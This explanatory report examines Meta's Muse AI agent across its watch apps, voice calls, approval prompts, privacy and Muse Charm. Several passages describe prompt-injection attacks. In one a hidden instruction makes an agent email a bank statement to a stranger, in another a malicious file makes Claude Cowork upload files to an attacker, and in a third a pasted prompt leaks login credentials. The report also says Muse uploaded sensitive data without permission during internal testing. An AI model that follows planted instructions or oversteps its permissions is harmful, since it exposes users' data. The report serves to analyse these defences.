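The matter reached Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends. In an internal post on 18 September, three Meta executives wrote that the effort had begun on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, after "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The teams reduced the number of systems the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that the agents and their host computers could connect to. Such limits remain useful after engineers fix a particular flaw, because they reduce the number of systems that the next attacker who escapes can reach.

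The executives wrote that the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after Muse was on sale. Outsiders had little chance to exploit the flaws before the launch because the public could not yet use Muse. Koebler describes no case of misuse. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

The unnamed employee who spoke to 404 Media was much less confident. The employee felt that managers wanted quick fixes that would not delay the launch, and described "half-baked protections being rushed out". The employee also said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable.

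The internal posts support the account of a rushed effort, but the judgement that the protections were inadequate comes from one person. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. Finding the flaws at that stage is also a sign that Meta's internal checks worked, at least in part. The timing is more worrying, because less than two weeks is a short time to repair and retest the main barrier between users.

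More flaws came to light after the watch apps arrived. On 24 November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

### Apps and the cloud

The flaw Wardle found was in an app on the user's own device. The flaw the bug bounty researcher found and those Meta's engineers found before the launch concerned the cloud machine.

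A flaw in the cloud can put many people at risk at once, including those who have never installed the Mac app. Meta can fix it without waiting for users to do anything. A flaw in an app endangers only that app's users, but the fix has to reach each of their devices, and some people put off updates for weeks.

Each new app also gives attackers another possible way to control the agent. Strong isolation in the cloud does not protect against a stolen token, because the cloud machine has to accept instructions from the user's own apps. A watch holds far fewer private files than a Mac, but if its Muse app stores a similarly powerful token, a flaw in the app could expose much more than the watch's contents.

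## November 2026: Muse on Apple Watch and Wear OS

### Voice calls and avatars

Meta added voice calls to Muse on 5 November 2026, four days before the watch apps arrived. Until then, Muse had mainly been a chat that Axios compares to a text thread. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced real-time conversation and "expressive avatars" for the Muse app on phones, the web and the Mac. The avatars are animated characters that react as the user speaks.

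A user starts a call by tapping a phone icon in the corner of the conversation screen. *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the avatar's lips move in time with its speech. Users can choose from hundreds of voices and can show the avatar beside the chat, fill the screen with it or hide it. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people could now "video chat" with Muse, but the announcement mentions only the avatar's face, not the user's camera.

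With dictation, the user sends one finished message and then waits for a reply. In a call, sound travels in both directions and the user can interrupt, so Muse has to keep listening while it speaks. Calls also use far more data. Five minutes of one person talking at uncompressed telephone quality comes to 2.4 megabytes, roughly 12,000 times the size of a 200-character message. Compression narrows the gap, but a call still strains a watch's connection and battery much more than dictation does.

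Meta suggests using calls to plan a trip from a vague idea or rehearse for a job interview, and promises in *Give Your Muse a Voice* that Muse will work on a request while the user is still talking. It also recommends calls to people who are out walking or have their hands full. A watch is handy in those situations, but the announcement did not mention watches. It named Meta's AI glasses and Muse Charm, its pocket-sized device, as the next products to get voice conversations.

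### The release on 9 November

On Monday 9 November, Meta updated its iPhone app to add Apple Watch support, MacRumors reported that day. AppleInsider published *Muse AI now available on Apple Watch, but don't bother with it* (2026) the same day. EconoTimes also dates Meta's announcement to 9 November and says it covered both Apple Watch and Wear OS. Meta had already released a separate iPad app.

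The official Muse account on X posted a picture of its mascot wearing smartwatches, with a caption about working "around the clock" from the wrist. The post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 22:25 UTC on 9 November, half an hour after MacRumors published its article. Mehta's article in Android Authority suggests a later date for Wear OS, because it was written on 11 November and says the picture was posted "earlier today". But it also cites a report on both watch apps that the website Gadgets and Wearables had published on 10 November.

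Meta therefore announced the two apps together, and Android Authority only covered them on 11 November. The post does not prove that every Wear OS owner could download the app immediately, since app stores often release software in stages.

### What the apps offer

The Muse mascot takes up most of the watch's screen. TechRadar's *Meta launches Muse AI agent for Apple Watch and Android Wear OS* adds that users see their own customised version, so Radochia's orange cat should appear on the wrist too. Mehta's description relies on the promotional picture from X, which does not show how the app displays a long reply. The mascot leaves little space for text, unless it shrinks or moves aside when Muse displays something.

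Both apps offer text, dictation and voice calls. Text is the slowest on a watch, but it is silent, so it suits a meeting or a train. Dictation is quicker for a request of a sentence or two. A call makes more sense when the user expects follow-up questions, such as which of three restaurants to book. Calls on the watch presumably use the voice system Meta launched four days earlier.

On the Apple Watch, Muse also has a complication, which MacRumors says is for quick access. There is no evidence that it also shows whether a task has finished or is waiting for an answer, though a complication could. Mehta could not confirm that Muse has a complication on Wear OS, though Wear OS supports them.

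### Requirements, price and countries

EconoTimes and Mehta name Apple Watch and Wear OS but give no models or minimum system versions, so it is unclear which watches can run the apps. People with older watches in particular may want to check the app's store listing first. Wear OS owners have another reason to check, because several manufacturers make these watches and a call needs both a microphone and a speaker.

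Muse does not appear to cost extra on a watch. Apple Watch support came as part of the iPhone app, which is free to download. Requests from a watch probably count towards the same allowance as requests from a phone, since the same agent handles both. Muse is only for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

The list of countries is also uncertain. On 5 November, *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* (Blake, 2026) reported that Muse was still missing from Canada's App Store. In October, Zuckerberg had given a combined number of Muse accounts for the United States and Canada, which seemed to imply that Canadians could use it. But Meta usually reports the two countries as a single region, so his figure is poor evidence of a Canadian launch.

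Voice calls may be available in fewer countries than the rest of the app. Meta introduced them only in the United States, and Gangwar confirmed that limit on 6 November. A British user might therefore be able to text Muse from a watch but not call it. Neither EconoTimes nor Mehta addresses this.

### A grocery order from the wrist

Suppose Daniel is cooking and notices he is running out of several things. He raises his wrist and dictates, "Order my usual pasta sauce, fifteen eggs and some milk for tomorrow morning." EconoTimes lists grocery ordering among the tasks Muse can do. The table combines what Meta has published about Muse in general with what reporters have written about the watch apps, and keeps guesses separate.

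| Step | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel dictates the order | Both watch apps accept dictation | Which device or server turns his speech into text |
| The request travels to Muse | Muse's phone and web versions connect directly to the user's virtual machine | Whether the watch also connects directly or goes through the phone |
| Muse fills a basket | Muse works in Meta's cloud and uses connectors or a browser | Which shops work well and how long the order takes |
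| Sentinel holds the purchase | Every purchase needs its own approval | Whether the approval request appears on the watch |
| Daniel answers | He can allow or refuse the purchase | Whether he can answer on the watch or needs his phone |
| Muse places the order and reports back | Muse buys only after approval | Whether the confirmation appears on the watch |

The first step can introduce a mistake that Muse's security system is not designed to catch. If the software transcribes "fifteen eggs" as "fifty", the safety models have no attack to detect. Sentinel, the program that checks Muse's outgoing actions, will hold the order for approval because it is a purchase, whatever the number of eggs. Muse might ask about the quantity, but Daniel should not rely on that. He has the best chance of catching the error when the text appears on the watch and when the approval request arrives. In a call,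 he could ask Muse to read the order back.

Dictation and calls may also differ in whether Meta receives Daniel's voice. Software on the watch or phone might convert dictated speech to text and send Meta only the text. A call almost certainly sends audio to Meta's servers, because a watch is far too small to run a model that can hold a conversation.

Once the request arrives, the watch has little left to do. Muse can look up the "usual" sauce in its stored notes if Daniel has ordered it before. An assistant without a memory would need the brand and jar size every time, which makes it less suited to a watch. Muse then adds the items to a basket through a connector or in its cloud browser. It would carry on even if the watch's screen went dark or its battery ran out.

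But the shop may have no delivery slots left for tomorrow morning. Muse then has to choose another time or ask Daniel, perhaps ten minutes after his request, while he is draining pasta. To be useful here, the watch app needs to send a notification he can answer in a few words. Apple and Google both support such notifications, but it is unclear how much Muse uses them.

It is similarly uncertain whether Daniel can approve the request on his watch. Mehta's summary says the Wear OS app lets people approve tasks, but the article's text says only that they "should" be able to. The second wording is safer because Mehta was relying on the picture and its caption. Mehta also notes that Meta had not clarified whether users can confirm payments on the watch. If they can't, Daniel will have to use his phone to complete the purchase.

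Calls complicate approval further. If Daniel tells Muse "yes, buy it" during a call, his words go to the model, but Sentinel gets approval directly from the user. Under the design Meta published in September, a spoken yes should not be enough, and Daniel would still have to answer a separate request on a screen. Meta could build a secure way to approve purchases by voice, but it did not mention one when it announced calls.

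### Where the agent runs

Mehta and Meta disagree about where the agent runs. Mehta writes that the Wear OS app still needs a phone "to run the agent", while Sheasha says the agent runs in Meta's cloud.

Sheasha is right on this point. Adwankar's examination of his own virtual machine supports Meta's description, and people can also use Muse in a web browser, without a phone. Mehta gives no technical source for the claim about phones. The mistake is understandable because most people watch Muse work on a phone.

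Muse can order groceries while the phone is off, but tasks that use the phone's own hardware, such as the Bluetooth scan in Wardle's demonstration, need the phone to be on.

### Whether the watch needs a phone nearby

The agent runs in the cloud, but the watch might still need a phone to reach it. Sheasha's account of how the other apps connect predates the watch apps by two months and does not cover them.

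Meta could have built the connection in two main ways. The watch app could hand each message to the Muse app on the phone, which would send it to the cloud and pass back the reply. Muse would then stop responding on the watch whenever the phone was off or out of reach. Alternatively, the watch app could contact the virtual machine directly, over whatever internet connection the watch has, so it could work without the phone. Meta could also have combined the two, for example by sending texts directly but requiring the phone for calls.

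Meta released the Apple Watch app with an update to the iPhone app. This does not show whether the watch app depends on the phone, because Apple allows a watch app that is included with an iPhone app to work independently.

It is not yet known whether Muse on a watch works without the phone, but an owner can find out in a few minutes by switching the phone off, checking that another app on the watch can load something from the internet, and texting Muse. The phone has to be completely off because the watch may still reach it from the next room over Bluetooth or the home Wi-Fi. If Muse replies, texts don't need the phone. Calls need a separate test.

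Whether the watch depends on the phone matters most to people who go running or shopping without one. If it does, they can't make new requests or answer Muse's questions until they get home. Muse Charm buyers need a phone to order the device and set it up, but it can then use Wi-Fi or its own mobile connection, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026).

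### Quicker access, but no new abilities

The watch apps make Muse quicker to reach. TechRadar says they save the seconds it takes to get a phone out of a pocket or log in to a laptop. EconoTimes lists tasks for watch users such as handling email, arranging meetings and dealing with bills, all of which Muse could already do from a phone.

EconoTimes and Mehta also don't mention any use of the watch's own sensors. An agent that could read a heart rate or detect a workout might adjust a training plan after a bad night's sleep. Muse could connect to some health apps before November, so it may be able to get such data from them without a Muse app on the watch.

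Saving a few seconds matters little when a task takes Muse ten minutes. It may matter more for requests that people would otherwise forget, such as a reminder they think of while climbing the stairs. Phone users with earphones already had much of this convenience, because Meta had added calls to the phone app first.

The watch may save more time in the middle of a task. If Daniel's phone is in a bag when an approval request arrives, he might not see it for an hour, and by then the delivery slot may be gone. A tap on the wrist could reduce that wait to a minute. This would be the best argument for the watch app, but only if the app can show approval requests and accept answers.

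The watch is fine for starting a job or hearing that it is done, but much less useful for looking at results. For a job like Radochia's eBay search, most people would want a bigger screen to compare the listings.

The number of people who use Muse on a watch is unknown. Sensor Tower's download estimates for September and October predate the watch apps. Later iPhone download figures may not help much either, because Apple Watch users get Muse with the same iPhone app as everyone else.

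### Meta's renewed interest in a watch of its own

On 4 December, less than a month after the release, Diaz (2026) reported in *Meta sees a place for itself in phones and watches* that Muse had led Meta to reconsider making a phone and a smartwatch, both of which it had explored before. Meta thinks the agent could make its watch "different enough" from those already on sale.

Meta would have more control if it made its own watch. Apple and Google decide how apps on the Apple Watch and Wear OS can use the microphone, run in the background and interrupt the user. Meta could design the watch around Muse, with a dedicated button for calls or a standard way to show approval requests, but the screen and battery would still be small.

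## First reactions: privacy, payments and approvals on a watch

### Convenience, a free tier and a mascot

Several of the first articles praised the watch apps, mainly for their convenience. Diaz (2026), in *AI on your wrist?*, called Muse accurate and fast, and considered the wrist a convenient place for it. TechRadar thought Muse would be "really quite helpful" in keeping people on time and on task, if they could accept giving it "total access" to their personal lives.

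"Total access" is an exaggeration, since users choose which accounts Muse can reach and whether it can do more than read them. But restricting access also makes Muse less useful. If it can see only a calendar, it can do little for someone who is out and about, so the people who gain most from the watch app will probably be those who have connected the most accounts.

Mehta attributes Muse's growing popularity to its cute visuals and how much it offers free users. The free tier's usefulness had surprised Android Authority's reviewers in October. Free access suits a watch app because owners can try it for a week before deciding whether it is better than taking out a phone.

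Mehta also puts the mascot at the centre of the app's appeal. A likeable character may encourage people to trust the software more than they should. In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, warned in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can suggest human-like thought or a duty to act in the user's best interest, and that current systems have neither. A talking orange cat could strengthen that impression, though EPIC's warning is about the word.

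The articles about the watch apps all appeared within three days of the release, so they are better evidence of first impressions than of how well the apps work after a month.

### AppleInsider's advice not to install the app

AppleInsider told readers on the day of the release not to install the Apple Watch app. It argued that Muse's inherent risk outweighs all the potential benefits, and it also objected to the privacy implications. The site had taken the same position a month earlier in *Meta's Muse is now on the iPad App Store. Leave it there* (2026).

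The objection is therefore mostly to Muse itself, and it applies in full to people who have never used the agent. Someone who already uses Muse on a phone has accepted most of the risk. The watch adds to that risk with one more app that can control the agent, a smaller screen for checking its work, and more requests spoken aloud.

AppleInsider's concern about risk has some support. NDTV, citing internal posts seen by Reuters, reported that Meta employees who tested Muse around the time of the launch had seen it upload sensitive information without permission and disconnect without explanation. Meta had not commented. NDTV didn't report how often this happened, or whether the uploads got past Sentinel or fell under a permission that someone had set too broadly. The security flaws that researchers and Meta's engineers found between August and November also support AppleInsider's concern.

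Writing for Meta, Sheasha concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but expects the safety systems to make them much less frequent and much less damaging. Sheasha made this forecast on launch day, and it is hard to check without knowing how many tasks go wrong.

Critics are more numerous on privacy. EPIC reports that many people have asked whether Muse is another ploy by Meta to gather as much personal data as possible. NDTV found similar reactions on X, where one user could not "even fathom" how much data Muse would capture and another joked about targeted advertising. A handful of posts is weak evidence of public opinion, and NDTV also found people who were excited to try Muse. Meta had other reasons to expect suspicion. Less than two weeks before the launch, it had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by several states over harm to social media users.

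Meta responds that it keeps Muse data away from its advertising systems, lets users opt out of AI training and plans an encrypted version that it cannot read. These promises mostly limit what Meta does with the data, and do little for people who object to one company holding so much of it.

A dispute in September showed how hard it can be for users to know what they have shared. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by The Verge about Jason Aten, a contributing editor at Inc. Muse asked Aten about a conversation in Apple's Messages app, although he said he had never given it access to his messages. Muse replied that it had seen the notification previews and had not been reading his texts.

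An AI model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, so this explanation may be wrong. If it is right, a user who refuses Muse access to an app can still reveal some of the app's contents to Muse in another way.

### What fits on the screen

AppleInsider's concern about risk applies particularly to approval requests, because the user has to spot any mistake from what the screen shows. If the watch apps display these requests at all, their usefulness will depend on which details they include.

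A watch display 3 centimetres wide and 3.5 high fits roughly eight lines of 20 characters at a readable size, or 160 characters in all. Buttons and the mascot would leave room for fewer. A 150-word email has about 900 characters.

| Request | What the user needs to check | Space needed on a watch |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply to a friend | Recipient and text | One screen |
| Email of 150 words | Recipient and full text | About six screens |
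| Email with an attachment | Recipient's address, text, file name and the file's contents | The address and file name fit, but most files do not |
| One pair of shoes | Model, size, seller, total and delivery date | One screen |
| Grocery order of 40 items | Every item and quantity, total and delivery time | At least five screens |

Someone who is walking or cooking may not scroll through six screens. A short summary would help with long emails, but the main model should not write it, for the same reason that Sentinel does not leave approval requests to the model. Having software outside the model copy the important details from the email would be safer.

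Which details an approval request shows matters more than how many. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction made Muse try to email Maria's bank statement to a stranger. Two lines with the stranger's full email address and the file name would be enough to alert her, even on a watch. Showing only the recipient's display name would be much less useful, because anyone can set up an email account under the name "Sam".

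A company's name can also be misleading. *How we contain Claude across products*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. A filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's own address. A person asked "Upload to Anthropic?" might well have allowed it too. For shared drives and similar services, an approval request needs to identify the receiving account as well as the company that runs the service.

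### Approval by reflex

An approval request is of little use if the user accepts it by reflex, even when it includes all the right details. Meta's executives raised this risk with Axios, and it is why Muse requests approval mainly for sensitive actions.

Anthropic has published some evidence on the problem from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Users approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts, but a user who read every prompt and never made a mistake would do the same if about 7% of the requests were bad.

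A better test would mix some plainly wrong requests in with the real ones and count how many people approve them. Running it on both phones and watches would show whether the smaller screen makes people less careful.

Anthropic also writes that people pay less attention to each approval request as the number grows, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. However, they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, so some may have stopped checking individual steps in order to watch the whole job.

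That habit works less well on a watch. A programmer can follow Claude Code's progress on a large screen and stop it when it goes off course, but someone using Muse on a watch sees almost nothing of the browser session in Meta's cloud. An approval request may be their only chance to notice a mistake.

Anthropic's first remedy, like Meta's, was to ask fewer questions. It let Claude Code read files and make changes inside the user's project without asking, but blocked network access by default. The number of prompts fell by 84%, so someone who had been getting 50 a day would get eight, which is few enough to read.

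The drawback is that software now has to decide which actions are safe to take without asking the user. Anthropic later added an automatic mode that approves safer actions, but it misses about 17% of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. That figure doesn't apply to Sentinel, a different system, but Meta's approach has the same weakness. If a user has let Muse tidy an inbox, it might archive an important message without asking, and the user would have to find the mistake in the activity log.

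Claude Code's users are also unusual in that most are programmers who can understand the commands they approve. Anthropic didn't expect the same of office workers, so it gave Claude Cowork firm limits that nobody has to interpret. Muse is for the general public, but a request like "send this email to Sam" is far easier to judge than a line of code. Muse's users therefore have a better chance of making good decisions than the comparison with Claude Code suggests, at least when the request is short.

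Paying attention to approval requests does not always protect users either. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an apparently ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included a hidden instruction to send the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Approval requests offer less protection against this kind of trick because the user expects the agent to act and has, in a sense, already asked it to. The same could happen to a Muse user who copies a supposedly useful prompt from a stranger.

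A watch could make reflexive approval more or less common. People are used to dismissing notifications on their wrists with one tap, often while doing something else. But a watch can also deliver the approval request sooner, while the user still remembers the task. Daniel is more likely to notice that Muse has ordered fifty eggs if the request arrives ten minutes after he dictated the order than if he finds it on his phone that evening.

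One sensible design would add a third button, "Decide on phone", to the usual two. People could tap it when a request is too long for the watch, and Muse could hold the action until they decide.

### Paying from the watch

In November, Mehta asked whether people can approve a purchase on the watch. Meta does not appear to have said by early December.

In Muse's other apps, the user approves the total in the chat interface, according to Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Stripe's wallet, Link, and Muse can pay them with the method the customer has saved in Link. At other shops, it can use a single-use virtual card from Link. The arrangement is for customers in the United States.

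The watch app is also a chat with Muse, so Meta may be able to show the same request there. But Stripe described Muse before the watch apps existed, so its description is not evidence that Meta has done this.

The hardware probably won't be an obstacle to approving payments on a watch. Apple Watch owners already pay in shops by pressing a button twice and holding the watch near a card reader. A watch with a passcode can also lock itself when it leaves the wrist, which would help stop a thief from approving purchases.

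Unlike a shopper in a store, someone buying through Muse sees a description of the goods rather than the goods themselves. The total fits easily on a watch, but the buyer can't tell much from it about what is in the basket. Thirty-five extra eggs might add about ten dollars to Daniel's bill, which he could overlook in a large grocery order.

Fortune (2026) describes an approach that could leave the user less to check at the end. The company behind an agent turns the user's request into limits that other systems can enforce, and the user approves them before the agent starts. In Fortune's example, an agent looking for a shirt may search for 15 minutes but may not buy anything or pass its purchasing power to another agent. The company also keeps the original request so investigators can later check whether the company translated it correctly.

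Muse users could set such limits on a phone, where there is room to read them. For a grocery order, the limits might include a maximum price and the usual quantities. The watch would then need to show only the total and anything unusual, such as fifty eggs. Users would still need to give final approval, but the request could be short enough to answer properly on a watch.

### Speech in public

Some privacy risks come more from the watch than from Meta. If someone on a train dictates "move my appointment at the fertility clinic" instead of typing it on a phone, nearby passengers can hear it. A call can reveal more, because Muse may read out a reply that mentions the clinic, the doctor or the date. Earphones keep the reply private, but people nearby can still hear the request.

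Typing on a watch protects privacy but is slow, so taking out the phone is usually better for sensitive subjects.

During a call, the microphone may also pick up bystanders' voices, which would then probably reach Meta with the rest of the audio. If Meta's AI training includes audio from calls, only the user can opt out.

Apple has faced a similar issue with Live Rewind, a feature on its newest watches that lets the wearer turn recent nearby speech into text. Fast Company Middle East reports that the watch constantly overwrites the audio it holds and transcribes it only when the wearer double-presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side. The watch then makes a sound to alert people nearby, even if it is muted or connected to headphones. Apple's listening features are also off by default.

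Muse's calls are less intrusive in one respect, because the user starts them and people nearby can hear the conversation. There is no sign that the watch app listens at other times. But bystanders may assume they are hearing an ordinary phone call and not realize that a company's AI system is at the other end.

### Health and location data

A watch can measure its wearer's heart rate and can often determine their location. Texting Muse requires neither, so users have good reason to ask whether the app collects this data.

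App stores require developers to disclose the types of data their apps may collect. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 31 types in Muse's disclosures. Only one other AI app in the comparison listed more.

The total is a rough measure of privacy. It counts an email address and a medical history as one type each, and it doesn't show how much data Meta collects or how often. An agent that shops, reads mail and manages a calendar will need more types of data than a chatbot that only answers questions. Surfshark made its count before the watch apps came out, so it can't show whether those apps read health or location data.

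Apple and Google require apps to get permission before reading heart rate or location, so watch owners can check whether Muse is getting this data directly from the watch. If no permission request appears, it isn't. Users who do see a request can refuse it and check that texting and calls still work, as they should.

However, refusing access on the watch may not keep the data from Muse, because a connected fitness app may already hold months of readings from the same watch. Muse may also get the user's location from the phone, as it did when Wardle used Muse to find an iPhone in Barcelona. To keep this information private, people have to check Muse's phone permissions and connected accounts as well as the watch settings.

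## December 2026: Muse Charm and the assistants built into watches

Muse came late to watches. By November 2026, Google's Gemini had been on Wear OS watches for more than a year, and Apple had announced a rebuilt Siri for the Apple Watch in June. Each assistant is made by the company that makes the watch's operating system, so owners can call it up by voice while doing something else. In December, Meta began selling Muse Charm, a device on which Muse has the same advantage.

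### Gemini on Wear OS

Google began replacing its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini on Wear OS watches in July 2025. Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the assistant that uses them. The watch version runs on Wear OS 4 or later, and Google announced it for its own Pixel Watch and for watches from Samsung, OnePlus, Xiaomi and others.

A user can open Gemini by saying "Hey Google", holding down a side button or tapping its icon. On the Pixel Watch 4, which came out later in 2025, they can also lift the watch towards their mouth and start talking.

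Gemini handles loosely worded requests better than its predecessor did. Someone at the gym can tell it their locker number and ask for it an hour later. If the user has connected Google's other services, Gemini can look for an address in Gmail or an appointment in Google Calendar. It can also set reminders, send messages and start a playlist. Most of these tasks take seconds, so they suit a watch.

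Those abilities date from 2025, and Google updates Gemini often, so they are the minimum Gemini can do. It is unclear how many people use it on a watch. In February 2026, the website StartupIntros wrote that Gemini had seen only limited adoption on the Pixel Watch, but it gave no figures.

### Siri AI on the Apple Watch

StartupIntros also listed the Apple Watch's lack of a conversational AI assistant as a weakness. Apple set out to fix that four months later with Siri AI, part of the 2026 version of watchOS. People open Siri by saying its name or holding the Digital Crown, and most models also let them raise their wrist and speak.

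Apple promises that Siri AI will hold back-and-forth conversations and answer questions using the user's own information, such as a driver's licence number, the door code for a holiday rental or something from a saved note. Siri AI can also look up information online, such as a ferry timetable.

Siri can also act inside apps. Apple's examples include sharing flight details with family, playing a song a trainer recommended and setting a new goal for the Activity rings, which track the wearer's daily exercise. A new Siri app keeps past conversations, so someone can ask a question on an iPhone and continue the conversation on the watch.

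When the user phones a business, the Call Context feature can automatically show relevant information from other apps, such as an airline confirmation code from an email. Muse could find the same code, but the user would have to ask for it during the call.

Apple published these descriptions in June, before the software's autumn release, so they are a better guide to what Apple intended than to what Siri AI can do in December. Companies sometimes delay AI features or limit them to certain languages, and Apple had announced Call Context only for English.

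### Quick requests and long jobs

Suppose Priya arrives at a rented cottage and can't remember the door code. She raises her wrist and asks Siri, which finds the code in her messages. Muse could find it too if she had connected the right account, but she would have to open the app first. For a request this short, opening the app might take longer than getting the answer.

Muse is more useful if the code is wrong, because Priya can ask it to email the owner, watch for a reply and look for a nearby hotel in case none comes. Muse would need her approval to send the email or book a room, but it could search while she waits in the car. None of Apple's examples for the watch requires the assistant to wait for somebody else and perhaps change its plan.

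The assistants also reach other companies' services in different ways. Siri generally relies on app developers to make particular actions available to it. This limits what it can do, but those actions tend to work reliably because the developers built them for the purpose. Muse can use a website without any work by the site's owner, but it has to handle changes to the site and blocks on automated visitors.

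Siri has an advantage with personal information because an iPhone owner's notes, messages and photographs are usually on the phone already. Gemini has a similar advantage with people who use Gmail and Google Calendar. A new Muse user has to connect each account, but can combine services from several companies.

Watch owners can use Muse alongside the built-in assistant. An Apple Watch owner, for example, can set a timer with Siri and have Muse handle the week's groceries, but has to remember which one does what. The built-in assistant will probably get most of the quick requests because it is always the easiest to reach.

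### The button and the spoken phrase

To respond to "Hey Google" or "Siri", a watch must listen for the phrase all the time. The maker can run this detection on low-power parts of the watch and let it continue while the screen is off. An ordinary app doing the same would drain the battery, and both operating systems restrict what apps can do with the microphone in the background.

Apple reserves the spoken phrase and the Digital Crown for Siri. Its list of new features in the 2026 watchOS doesn't include a way to assign either to another assistant. The same release puts the Siri app at the centre of a redesigned app grid. The grid also highlights recently used apps, so Muse may appear close by for people who use it often.

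Because of a Japanese competition law, Apple has let iPhone owners in Japan open another company's voice assistant with the side button since December 2025. This exception doesn't extend to the watch, but it suggests that the restriction is largely a business decision rather than a technical one.

Wear OS is less uniform because each manufacturer decides what its buttons do. Samsung lets Galaxy Watch owners choose which app a double press of the upper button opens, so they should be able to choose Muse. Holding the button down can only trigger one of a short list of functions, which includes Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. "Hey Google" always opens Gemini.

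The Apple Watch Ultra, Apple's most expensive model, has an extra Action button that can run a shortcut, a small automation the owner sets up. A shortcut might be able to open Muse. On any watch, the owner can also try asking the built-in assistant to open the Muse app, then speaking to Muse. This takes two spoken steps, but it could help someone with flour on their hands.

Meta's Apple Watch complication narrows the gap with Siri, because tapping the watch face is about as quick as holding down a button. But it only helps while the watch face is showing. A runner using the workout app would have to leave it to find Muse, whereas Siri answers from any screen.

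Apple now lets wearers select an item in the Smart Stack, a scrolling set of small information panels, by tapping their thumb and index finger together. Meta has not announced a Muse panel for the Smart Stack, but if it offers one, wearers could open the agent with one hand.

### Malibu 2

Meta has tried more than once to make its own watch, which would give it control of the buttons. In 2022, Bloomberg reported that Meta had halted work on a smartwatch with two cameras. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had revived its plans under the code name Malibu 2. According to a summary of that report by StartupIntros, Meta had shelved the project to concentrate on the smart glasses it makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica.

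Meta planned to sell Malibu 2 later in 2026, with health sensors and its chatbot, Meta AI. StartupIntros saw the assistant as the watch's main selling point, since the Apple Watch already dominated health tracking. It also thought that shipping nearly 6 million pairs of glasses in 2025 had encouraged Meta to try again.

The assistant became a weaker selling point in June, when Apple announced one of its own. By early December, Meta had not released a watch or said publicly what had happened to Malibu 2. On 4 December, Diaz reported in *Meta sees a place for itself in phones and watches* that Muse had led Meta to reconsider making a smartwatch. This suggests that the February plan had stalled, but doesn't establish whether Meta cancelled it.

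### How Muse Charm reached the shops

The hardware that appeared in 2026 was Muse Charm, not a watch. Zuckerberg showed it in September at the end of the keynote at Meta Connect, the company's annual conference. TechRadar's *Meta just announced an AI Tamagotchi* described a tiny silver square with a hanging strap and compared it to the egg-shaped digital pet of the 1990s. Zuckerberg said the device wasn't ready but that Meta hoped to ship it by the holidays.

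Charm is the first product of a design studio that Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino built at Meta after leaving Apple, according to Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026). Dye had led the design of Apple's software interfaces, including the Apple Watch's. The studio was about a year old when Charm went on sale.

Meta opened US orders for Muse Charm on 1 December at $299 and released it two days later. At first, customers had to order it by asking Muse. GeekRadar explains that the buyer requests a Charm in the phone app, reviews the purchase and authorises it. When an Engadget reporter tried this, Muse first had to set up a payment method. The process also demonstrates that Muse can shop, and it meant the first customers already had the agent. According to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), the company's Meta Lab stores sell the Charm too.

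Only adults in the United States can buy the Muse Charm. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) notes that Meta has not announced a European release, so British users, who got Muse in November, still have to use it on a phone, computer or watch.

### Screen, controls and cameras

Charm has a 2-inch OLED touchscreen. Gizchina lists a 5-megapixel front camera, a 9-megapixel rear camera, a speaker, microphones and a fingerprint sensor. The owner can keep it in a pocket, clip it to a bag or use the strap. The battery lasts up to 24 hours, the same as Apple promises for the Series 12.

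The screen is hardly bigger than a watch's. A square display with a 2-inch diagonal has an area of 2 square inches, or about 1,290 square millimetres, which is 8% more than the larger Series 12 and a third more than the smaller one. A 150-word email would take about five screens to read instead of six. The mascot also takes up room. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) describes it as the main thing on the display.

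Speech is therefore the main way to use the device, according to a MacRumors report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Muse Charm*. The owner presses a button on the side and talks. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Muse Charm launches in the US* that the fingerprint sensor is in this button, so a single press can open Muse and check who is asking. The check matters more than it would on a watch because a Charm can fall off a bag unnoticed.

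The cameras let the owner show Muse an object instead of describing it. For example, someone replacing an unusual light bulb could hold up the old one and ask Muse to add a new one to a shopping list. This avoids dictation errors, such as a wrong model number. Meta says the cameras take pictures only when the owner asks or taps the screen.

Charm can also take notes during a meeting. Meta's product page shows live notes on the screen, along with a reminder to leave for a birthday party and an offer to book a flight to Rome after the price has dropped. The flight offer suits a small screen because the user has already said where they want to go and mainly needs to check the price and dates. The meeting notes require more care because several US states, including California, generally require everyone's consent before someone records a private conversation.

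Gizchina also reports that Charm owners can review and approve actions before Muse spends money or sends something. Meta has been less clear about whether its watch apps allow this. If approval works well on Charm's 2-inch screen, Meta would have little technical reason to leave it off a large watch, whose screen is almost the same size.

### Using Charm without a phone

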